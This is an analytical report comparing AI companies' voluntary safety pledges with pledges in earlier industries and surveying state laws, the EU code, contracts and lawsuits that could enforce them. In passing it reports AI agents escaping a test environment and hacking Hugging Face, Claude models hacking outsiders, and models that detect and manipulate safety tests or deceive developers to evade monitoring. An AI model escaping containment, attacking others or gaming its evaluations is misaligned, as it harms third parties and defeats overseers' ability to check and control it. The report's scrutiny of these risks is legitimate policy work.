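The five developers have all promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the September 2026 accord, to hire outside auditors. Their records on laws that would require similar conduct differ:

| | Made both pledges? | Position on laws requiring similar conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Sought changes to SB 1047, then cautiously supported it; supported SB 53; circulated a federal bill that would have overridden SB 53 |
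| OpenAI | Yes | Opposed SB 1047; sought another way to comply with SB 53; supported the RAISE Act; objected to the Massachusetts bill but suggested an alternative |
| Google | Yes | Opposed SB 1047; signed the European code |
| Meta | Yes | Opposed SB 1047; refused to sign the European code |
| xAI | Yes | Musk supported SB 1047; the company signed one chapter of the European code |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No, as it does not develop frontier models | Opposed SB 1047; its founders fund a campaign to override state laws |

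Writing about SB 1047 in 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely said that AI's leaders want regulation "until someone tries to regulate them" (Lovely 2024). This fairly described OpenAI that year, but not Anthropic or Musk, and OpenAI has since supported a state law.

SB 53 was a better test than SB 1047 of whether companies would accept their own pledges as law. Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53* describes it as putting "legal teeth" behind practices that most frontier companies already followed, including the frameworks they had promised at Seoul. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, while OpenAI asked for a different way to comply.

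But legislators removed SB 53's requirement for outside audits in September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, AiNews reported. SB 53 therefore does not show whether the companies would accept a law requiring such audits, which they have since promised the White House.

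## What separated the pledges that held from those that did not

Nine pledges from the six industries are well enough documented to compare.

| Pledge | Threat of a rule | Outside verification | Sanction | Cost of keeping it | Precision of the target | Firms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators, 1979 | High throughout | Institute's inspectors, plus federal ones | Bad ratings, higher premiums, suspension, referral to the regulator | Moderate, partly repaid by fewer shutdowns | High | All operators (22 in 2025) | Largely held |
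| Chemical makers, 1988 | High at first | None until audits of management systems in 2005 | Expulsion, not used for poor performance | High for emissions, lower for safety | Low | Over 100 | No extra cut in emissions, probably fewer accidents |
| Cigarette advertising, 1964 | High, then lower after 1965 | An administrator, soon sidelined | $100,000 fine, apparently never imposed | High | Mixed | 9 | Broken |
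| DuPont, 1975 | Low from 1981, high from 1986 | None | None | High until a rule made substitutes profitable | Low | 1 | Phase-out announced after 13 years |
| Car emissions, 1998 | High | Official figures, for the industry's average only | A law if the target was missed | High | High for the industry, none for each company | About 10 | Missed, with 70% of the cut made |
| Car brakes, 2016 | Moderate | Public reports on each company | Bad publicity | Low | High, but undemanding | 20 | Met |
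| Salt, 2003 | Moderate, with repeated warnings | Public agency's database and surveys | None | Low, in small steps | High | Many | 40% of the intended fall in intake |
| Responsibility Deal, 2011 | Low | Mostly companies' own reports | None | Low | Low | Many | Little new action |
| Sugar in food, 2016 | Moderate | Public agency's measurements | None | Low for yogurt, high for chocolate | High | Many | 3.5% cut against a target of 20% |

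The nuclear, braking and salt pledges did best. Each set a clear standard, outsiders tracked the companies' progress, and the companies could afford to comply. The sugar programme also had a clear target and public measurement. Makers of cereals and yogurts got most of the way to the target, while chocolate makers made almost no progress, which suggests that cost mattered more than measurement. Chemical makers probably reduced accidents before anyone outside checked their work, because safety often paid for itself, but they made no extra cuts in emissions.

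A promise that companies kept tends to look cheap in hindsight, so estimates made beforehand are a more reliable measure of its cost. DuPont's promise was expensive by this measure, because manufacturers already expected substitutes for CFCs to cost far more than CFCs.

The threat of a rule does not explain which pledges held. Cigarette makers in 1964 and European carmakers in 1998 both faced a high threat, and neither group kept its promise. The threat better explains changes over time. For example, DuPont stopped its research on substitutes when the threat faded and resumed it when the threat returned.

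Written penalties also did not reliably predict which pledges held. The cigarette makers' pledge carried the largest fine in the table and failed, while the carmakers' pledge to provide better brakes carried no fine and held. The nuclear institute's ratings mattered because an insurer and a federal regulator could act on them. The number of firms had no clear relation to whether a pledge held, though a table of twenty companies is easier to publish than one of several thousand.

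Nine pledges are too few to separate six factors, so larger studies are needed to test these impressions.

### Companies that promised to police themselves

Since 1995 the EPA has reduced penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. A company that uses this policy is in effect promising to police itself. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) tested when companies keep that promise. Using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, they compared facilities that had made the commitment with others that had not, and looked for what distinguished those whose compliance improved.

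Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had poor compliance records. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a company's own sense of obligation but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The evidence for this was strong for facilities with clean records, but not for those with worse ones. Regulators also inspected self-policing facilities less, which makes sense for a company with a good record but could remove the scrutiny that made the commitment work.

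The finding about threats can be reconciled with the economists' model, in which companies restrain themselves because they fear a law, because signing a pledge and keeping it are separate decisions. A factory manager who receives a threatening letter can end the immediate danger by signing. After that, the manager has a reason to do the work only if someone will come back to check, or if the company wanted to do it anyway. The 1998 agreement on car emissions fits this account. Carmakers made their offer within weeks of seeing what a law might contain, but the agreement hid each company's results.

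Regulators may also threaten the companies they trust least, some of which would have broken their promises without any threat. A record of past violations includes only part of what an inspector knows about a company, so it is uncertain how much of the difference the threat caused.

The kind of threat also matters. Short and Toffel studied threats of penalties under a law that already applied, whereas carmakers and food companies faced a possible new law. The British salt programme made progress while ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate, but a public agency was also measuring the results. A threat probably works best when it continues after companies sign a pledge and depends on results that someone other than the companies measures.

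Ruvinsky, summarising the research for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, reports Short's view that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". They can do that only if companies disclose enough for outsiders to check, and the chemical makers' association resisted such disclosure.

### What reviews of voluntary programmes found

Reviews of environmental programmes have generally found small effects. *Reality Check*, a 2007 collection edited by Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer, examined programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan and found that they typically improved results by around 5 per cent. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled earlier studies in 2008 and found that participants did no better on average than companies outside the programmes. These results make the braking pledge look unusual, although findings about pollution programmes may not apply well to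 promises to fit a safety device.

Some of the weak results may be due to companies free-riding on the reputation that a pledge earns, a problem Prakash discusses. A certificate or logo can help by showing customers which companies have joined, but it helps much less if companies can get it without changing anything, as chemical makers could before 2005. Large companies sometimes tolerate free-riding because they receive most of the goodwill themselves.

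Prakash also cites a ranking of audits by how much outsiders trust them. From least to most credible, the auditors are:

1. the company's own staff
2. managers from the industry association
3. outsiders whom the company pays
4. outsiders whom the company does not pay.

The nuclear institute's inspections are on the second step, yet they appear to have achieved more than the paid outside audits that chemical makers adopted in 2005. Those audits checked only management systems, and an independent auditor is of limited use if the pledge requires little.

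Companies may also resist outside audits unless they can control who sees the results. American companies wanted legal confidentiality for audits under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, because an audit might uncover evidence of violations. The EPA refused. By March 2001, only 1,420 American facilities were certified, compared with 6,261 in Japan. Prakash thinks the dispute over confidentiality helps explain the low American figure.

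### Video-game ratings

The American video-game industry fought laws restricting game sales but kept its promise. After congressional hearings on violent games, it set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994 to label games by age. Large retailers promised not to sell games rated M, meaning suitable for ages 17 and over, to younger customers without a parent's permission.

Several states tried to make such restrictions compulsory, and the industry sued. California's 2005 law would have fined sellers up to $1,000 for supplying certain violent games to minors. In June 2011 the Supreme Court struck it down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, holding that games are protected speech.

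Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission had been sending unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds into shops to test the promise:

| Year of survey | Teenagers who could buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

Over the first ten years, the share of teenagers who could buy music with an explicit-content warning fell only from 85 to 64 per cent, so a general trend towards stricter shops does not explain most of the change in games. The music warning did not specify an age, so cashiers had no clear rule to apply.

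Keeping their promise cost the retailers little. Parents bought or approved many of their children's games, so refusing a teenager at the till often only delayed the sale. Cashiers only had to read the rating and check the customer's age, and the government published the results. Publishers also had reason to cooperate with the rating board, since console makers and most large shops would not accept unrated games.

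The threat of legislation may have contributed to the improvement, since much of it came while states were passing laws. But the Supreme Court largely removed that threat in 2011, and the 2012 survey result was no worse. One later survey cannot show that the promise held indefinitely, and tests in shops could not measure how many teenagers played the games at home or downloaded them.

The industry's compliance also helped it defeat the law. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion cited the commission's finding that the game industry "outpaces the movie and music industries" in keeping adult material from children. The court thought the voluntary system left only a modest gap for California to fill. This was an unusually respectable way to forestall regulation, because the companies had evidence from a government agency that their alternative worked.

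### Whether lobbying is evidence of insincerity

Comparing the six industries cannot establish whether companies that lobby against a rule are more likely to break their pledges. All six were chosen partly because their companies had opposed a rule, so there is no group that made pledges without opposing one. But companies can oppose a rule and still keep a promise. Nuclear operators resisted a federal training rule while building the accreditation programme they had promised, and kept the programme after the rule was in place.

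Lobbying against a rule is weaker evidence that a company's pledge was insincere the further the rule goes beyond the pledge. Suppose that half of the companies making a pledge are insincere, and that a law requiring the same conduct would be opposed by 90 per cent of the insincere companies and, because of lawsuits or paperwork, 40 per cent of the sincere ones. Out of 100 companies, 45 insincere and 20 sincere ones would oppose the law, so a company that opposed it would have a 69 per cent chance of being insincere, up from 50 per cent. If the law went much further than the pledge and 80 per cent of sincere companies opposed it, that chance would be only 53 per cent.

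These numbers are invented, but the comparison explains why the carmakers' lawsuit over the much stricter 2024 braking rule is such weak evidence about their 2016 promise. Similarly, opposition to SB 1047 was weaker evidence against AI companies because the bill included provisions on liability. Opposition to a bill that only required them to publish and follow a safety framework would have been stronger evidence.

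Lobbying against outside scrutiny is more worrying than lobbying against a fine or a technical requirement. A company that intends to keep a promise can still object to either, but it benefits when outsiders can confirm that it kept its word. If it has legitimate secrets to protect, it can propose a confidential inspector. The chemical makers' campaign against disclosure is therefore stronger evidence of insincerity than the nuclear operators' objections to a rule.

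### How credible the AI pledges are

AI companies face a real but uneven threat of regulation. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, but the federal government could override some of their rules. Judging by DuPont's laboratory, companies may do less to prepare for expensive safeguards if they come to think regulation is unlikely.

Outside verification is better than it was in 2023. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR have tested its models. The signers of the September 2026 accord have promised to hire auditors, who would be on the third level of the ranking Prakash cites because the companies pay them. The signers have not agreed on a common standard for a safe model, so they could repeat the chemical makers' experience with certification.

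The targets vary in precision even within one company's policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and one way to cross it is for AI capabilities to progress twice as fast as before. If what the policy calls effective scale normally grew 9-fold in a year, twice the rate would mean 81-fold growth, or two normal years' growth in one. This is much clearer than DuPont's "reputable evidence", but Anthropic decides whether the doubling has occurred and whether AI plausibly caused it. The policy also describes its safety roadmap as a set of public goals, "not hard commitments".

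The accord has no penalty for breaking it, though state laws make some narrower duties legally binding. With only six signers, the public can follow each one, as it could with the twenty carmakers. Rivals outside the accord, including those in China, can continue no matter what the six do.

Some promises are far harder to keep than others. Companies of this size can easily afford to publish a safety framework, test models and hire an auditor, and outsiders can check at least whether they have done so. Most of the leading developers will probably keep these promises, sometimes late. It is harder to predict whether they will keep promises to adopt stronger safeguards against misuse, because these can annoy customers and slow down products, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted some.

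A promise to stop developing a model is the least credible kind of pledge. Stopping could mean losing a lead and a large part of revenue, and the company that made the promise usually decides for itself whether the condition for stopping has been met. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that if admitting a model has crossed a threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to show whether any company would accept a long one.

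### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

Anthropic has attracted the most criticism on this point, partly because it has promised more than other companies. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The statement also says that Anthropic uses its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

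The signers include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Max Tegmark, who founded a group that campaigns against AI risks, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Many of the signers have no special knowledge of Anthropic's conduct, so the charges have to be judged on the evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers cited Anthropic's pitch to investors about self-improving AI, its removal of the promise to pause, and its lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

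Anthropic published its reasons for dropping its promise to pause, so it did not do so quietly. A better criticism is that it had let people misunderstand the promise before then. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to cover any competitor about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was unconditional, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic did not correct them.

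"Self-serving" describes parts of the federal bill that Anthropic circulated better than it describes the company's whole lobbying record, which includes its endorsement of SB 53.

The strongest defence of Anthropic is that some of its choices have lost it money or political favour. Amodei made this argument in October, before the statement appeared, in reply to nine criticisms from Nathan Calvin of Encode (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He cited the company's support for SB 53, its strict filters against biological weapons, its delay in releasing its Mythos model, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

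Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the removal of the promise to pause. Amodei regarded the spending as ordinary business and defended removing the promise as necessary flexibility. He accepted that the company could have handled some other matters better, including a letter to Congress about incidents in which its Claude models hacked outsiders.

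Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises Anthropic, agrees that its sacrifices were substantial but thinks that circumstances forced it to act in several cases. The sacrifices are better evidence than statements of concern. They show that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but none of them required it to give up its position at the frontier. Amodei's strategy depends on keeping that position, which he argues gives a company much more power to raise its competitors' standards.

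Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's February policy but came to view it more favourably. They think honesty about what a company will do is better than a promise it would not keep, and they value the new risk reports, which also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. They note that Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards already in place. But under that version of the policy, the company still set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact, and the reports were subject to independent review only in narrow circumstances.

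The statement's conclusion that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" depends on what "safe" means. If it means that a company would stop before creating a serious risk of catastrophe, whatever its rivals did, Anthropic no longer promises this. If it means taking more care than competitors, the statement offers little evidence either way, because it doesn't compare the companies in detail.

### Whether one company can hold back alone

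Employees of other AI companies also support Anthropic's argument that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that the signers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that no company could risk slowing down by itself.

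The prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would gain if they cooperated. Suppose that two companies each decide whether to pause, and that these are the benefits to one of them:

| | Its rival pauses | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 3 | 0 |
| It continues | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets 1 more by continuing than by pausing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and get 1 each. If both paused, they would get 3 each. A voluntary promise to pause does not change these numbers, but a penalty of 2 for continuing would. A company that continued would then get 2 if its rival paused and lose 1 if its rival continued. Pausing would bring 3 and 0 in the same two cases, so each company would do better to pause.

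But the companies may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. If a company believes that winning the race carries a serious risk of disaster, racing ahead of a paused rival may be worth only 2 to it, less than the 3 from a joint pause. Each company would then want to pause as long as it was confident that the other had paused too, and reliable inspection could be enough to sustain the pause without any penalty. Anthropic's policy includes commitments of this kind, which apply when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions.

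Both versions assume that one company's pause has no effect on anyone else. Williams and Freund doubt this, because a pause by a leading company would be a believable sign that it thought the danger was serious, and could push governments to act. The company would attract less attention if it called the risk unacceptable in a report while defending the release of the model. Anthropic also gave up its promise in anticipation of a situation in which one developer pauses while others race on without strong protections, which it acknowledges in the policy "has not yet arisen".

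The race argument is a good reason to doubt unilateral promises, but Williams and Freund point out that it is an even better reason to want a binding rule. A company that says competition prevents it from stopping should support a law that would stop its competitors too. Nate Soares, who signed the November statement, makes a similar demand in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026). He is unsure whether it is moral to build dangerous technology more safely than others would, but argues that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances.

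Anthropic has partly met this demand. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, had to set the rules. But Anthropic's draft bill included no way to slow the race. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, explained that Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this explanation and objects that legislators treat a circulated bill as what a company is asking for. The novelty of the ideas explains why the draft omitted them, but not why it would have overridden existing state rules in the meantime.

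### Where AI differs from the earlier industries

Tobacco executives spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, and DuPont long disputed the evidence about CFCs. By contrast, the leaders of several AI companies openly warn that their products could cause a catastrophe, and some of their staff have asked the government for help in slowing down. These statements make it easier for legislators to establish that there is a problem. But an AI company's public concern is a weaker sign of restraint than the same concern would have been from a cigarette maker, because AI companies continue to build the product while warning about it.

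The earlier industries mostly learned from past harm. The nuclear institute followed an accident, and the phase-out of CFCs followed measured losses of ozone. AI has already caused security incidents that companies can learn from, but the pledges to stop are meant for dangers so severe that waiting for one to occur could be disastrous. Companies and regulators therefore have to act on forecasts, which people will dispute more than a count of car crashes.

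AI products also change much faster. Carmakers had more than six years to fit a known device, and food companies could lower salt a little at a time. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, four of them between April and July 2026 or shortly before. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes this quickly, but it is then hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise or replaced it.

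An AI model can interfere with its own safety test. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and that they might one day do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that made its diesel cars recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI model, however, could mislead its testers without anyone at the company intending it. Unlike the inspectors of reactors and bread, an auditor would then have to establish both that the company was honest and that the model's behaviour in the test was a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

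## Ways to make safety commitments enforceable

A promise becomes enforceable when someone outside the company can find out whether the company kept it and penalize the company if it did not. Most AI safety pledges meet neither condition. Legislators, regulators, trade unions and courts have found ways to meet both, though companies can still partly evade each one.

### State laws that bind companies to their own frameworks

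California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the security of model weights, and the risks of models a company uses only internally. The company decides what to promise on each subject. Legislators noted in the law's findings that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported enough to protect the public.

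New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's wording. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and put the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The other two columns below come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

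| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
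| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

In California, nobody outside an AI company routinely checks whether it follows its safety framework. The state's emergency services office receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models, but it keeps them confidential, and its yearly public report will not name companies. Employees who work on these risks can report violations, and the law protects them from retaliation.

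Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking a framework, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company with revenue above $500 million, and 0.002 per cent for a company with revenue of $50 billion. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a company that broke its framework with five models might face five penalties. New York originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

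A company can also change its framework when a promise becomes inconvenient, as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It could probably drop a safeguard on 1 March, release a model without it on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March without breaking the law. Legislators could prevent this by requiring companies to announce a weaker framework before relying on it.

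A company can also promise less from the start. The document Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53 leaves out its former promise to pause, and none of the three states sets a minimum level of safety. A specific framework therefore exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one. This is a serious weakness of laws that enforce whatever a company chooses to write, and only a minimum standard set by someone else would remove it.

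### SB 53's first year

The first public accusation came within weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework (Fortune, February 2026). OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk because of its potential for cyberattacks. A dispute like this depends on how to read a document that the accused company wrote, so vague wording helps the company.

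A bigger test came in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. California officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
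2. a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
3. a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
4. a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A hack that injures nobody does not fit the first or third definition, and it fits the second only if it does enormous damage. The fourth is the closest, but someone would have to show that the deception had increased the risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his stronger earlier bill. A simpler fix would be to make companies report near misses, as airlines do, since these are the best warning a regulator is likely to get.

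There seems to be no public record yet of a penalty under SB 53. When California sued OpenAI over the hack, it cited older laws on the first page of its complaint.

The computing threshold may also become outdated quickly. As developers learn to train better models with less computing power, training a dangerous model can take fewer than 10^26 calculations. California's technology department has to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. New York gave more power to a new office in its financial regulator. The office can write rules and add reporting requirements. It will charge developers for its costs, and can fine them $1,000 for each day they fail to file a basic disclosure statement.

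*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the decision to start with disclosure. It argues that legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. It also argues that SB 53 produces evidence for better rules later. The paper calls on California to improve its capacity to test models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case shows how badly the state needs to hear about them.

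### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring yearly audits. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departures from the law, including departures from the company's own framework. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

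But the company chooses the auditor, and the law doesn't stop it from hiring a more lenient one the following year. It can make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These limits help protect secrets from theft, but they also make it harder for an auditor to prove a disputed finding. The state receives only the redacted report. And like the auditors who certified chemical makers' management systems, an auditor in Illinois could approve a company that had carefully followed a weak framework.

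The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because the large developers operate nationwide. If so, the laws also weaken the complaint about a patchwork of state rules, though a federal override could still cancel them.

### The European code of practice

The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The code explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements, and independent experts drafted it with advice from companies and campaigners.

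Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. The European Commission mainly checks whether signers follow it. A company that has not signed, such as Meta, has to show that its own methods are adequate and can expect more questions.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a danger, and businesses that build products on a model can complain to it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

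The code would also have covered an incident like the Hugging Face hack more directly, because it gives signers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. However, the Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, so it may not cover an experimental model that never leaves an American laboratory. Companies also have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

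Signers can avoid some outside testing by arguing that a new model is similar to one already shown to be safe. This exemption prevents needless testing of minor updates, but the company is the first to judge which models are similar. The Commission can challenge that judgement only if it has staff who understand the models as well as their developers do.

The details are easier to update in a code than in a law, and the Commission can change the computing threshold without new legislation. Four months is too short to tell how firmly the Commission will use its powers. The European car emissions agreement shows that a published threat of enforcement does not guarantee compliance, but the Commission can now fine individual companies, which it could not do under that agreement.

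### The Bangladesh Accord

Companies can also make their promises binding by contract, without a new law. Clothing companies did this after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors working for Western buyers had inspected factories in the building.

Within weeks, clothing brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. A group of mostly North American companies, including Walmart and Gap, set up a rival, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its members made commitments to one another but gave unions no right to enforce them.

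| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 200 | Fewer than 30 |
| Factories | About 1,600 | More than 600 |
| Who could act against a company | Unions, through binding arbitration | Other members, mainly by expulsion |
| Repairs completed by late 2018, by its own figures | About 90% | 93% |

Under the Accord, independent engineers inspected each factory and published what they found. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any that refused to make them. If a union thought a brand had broken its promise, it could complain to a committee with equal numbers of union and brand representatives. Either side could then take the dispute to an arbitrator, whose decision a court in the brand's home country could enforce.

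In 2016, the unions used this power against two brands, accusing them of failing to make suppliers repair their factories on time and of not helping to pay for the repairs. Both cases went to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, and both brands settled before a final ruling. Neither brand's name was made public, and the terms of the first settlement, in December 2017, are secret. In the second, a month later, the brand agreed to pay $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers.

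On repair figures alone, the binding Accord did no better than the non-binding Alliance. Most factories in both programmes missed their original deadlines. Both programmes published inspection results and cut off factories that refused to cooperate, and outside inspection may have mattered more than the right to go to arbitration. The comparison is imperfect because the Accord covered more than twice as many factories, and because the Alliance worked alongside a stricter rival and would have suffered from looking worse.

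The Accord outlasted the Alliance, which closed at the end of 2018, as planned. Brands and unions renewed the Accord and later extended the model to Pakistan.

An AI version of the Bangladesh Accord would need an organization to fill the unions' role. The six companies that signed the White House accord could sign a contract with an independent safety body, giving it the right to inspect them and take them to arbitration. Large customers could sign as well. The Bangladesh Accord worked by binding the buyers, who then put pressure on factories. Banks or hospitals could similarly agree not to buy models from a developer that had failed an inspection.

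But nobody can force a company to sign such a contract or renew it, and foreign rivals could stay out. An AI company ordered to shelve its best model also has much more reason to fight than a brand facing a $13,000 repair. A contract would probably work better for inspections and security standards than for a promise to stop development.

### Lawsuits over broken promises

A company may already be breaking consumer-protection law if its voluntary safety promises mislead customers. In 1998 a Californian activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike over its public claims about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's highest court decided in 2002 that the state's laws against false advertising and unfair competition could apply to such claims. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million.

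Nike stopped publishing its social responsibility reports for a few years, citing Kasky's lawsuit. This is the best evidence that companies say less once their statements can be used against them. Liability can still be worthwhile, since a false report can be worse than none, but it works best alongside a law that requires companies to report. In 2004 California's voters limited private suits like Kasky's to people who had lost money or property, but the attorney general can still sue without meeting that requirement.

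On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the same unfair-competition law. In the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its agents under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that the company had missed or ignored signs weeks earlier that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

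The gap between what OpenAI said about its oversight and what it did is the part of the case that resembles a broken pledge. Bonta also argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a claim that does not depend on any promise. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the hack.

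California's unfair-competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court found that a false claim had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a separate violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Courts have wide discretion over how to count violations, so the total is unpredictable. A court could also order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which could matter more than the penalties.

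Other suits rely on similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). After the Hugging Face hack, 15 states jointly demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm have brought a class action under California's computer-fraud law, Duball reports. That case could also succeed without a broken promise.

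At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims. In 2012 Facebook settled the commission's charges that it had misled users about their privacy by agreeing to a binding order. In 2019 it paid $5 billion after the commission concluded that it had broken that order. Facebook faced little penalty for the first broken promise, but the settlement made its later promises legally binding. The commission's chairman now helps lead President Trump's AI task force, so the White House's preference for self-policing may affect how eagerly the commission pursues AI companies.

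### What a stock-market listing adds

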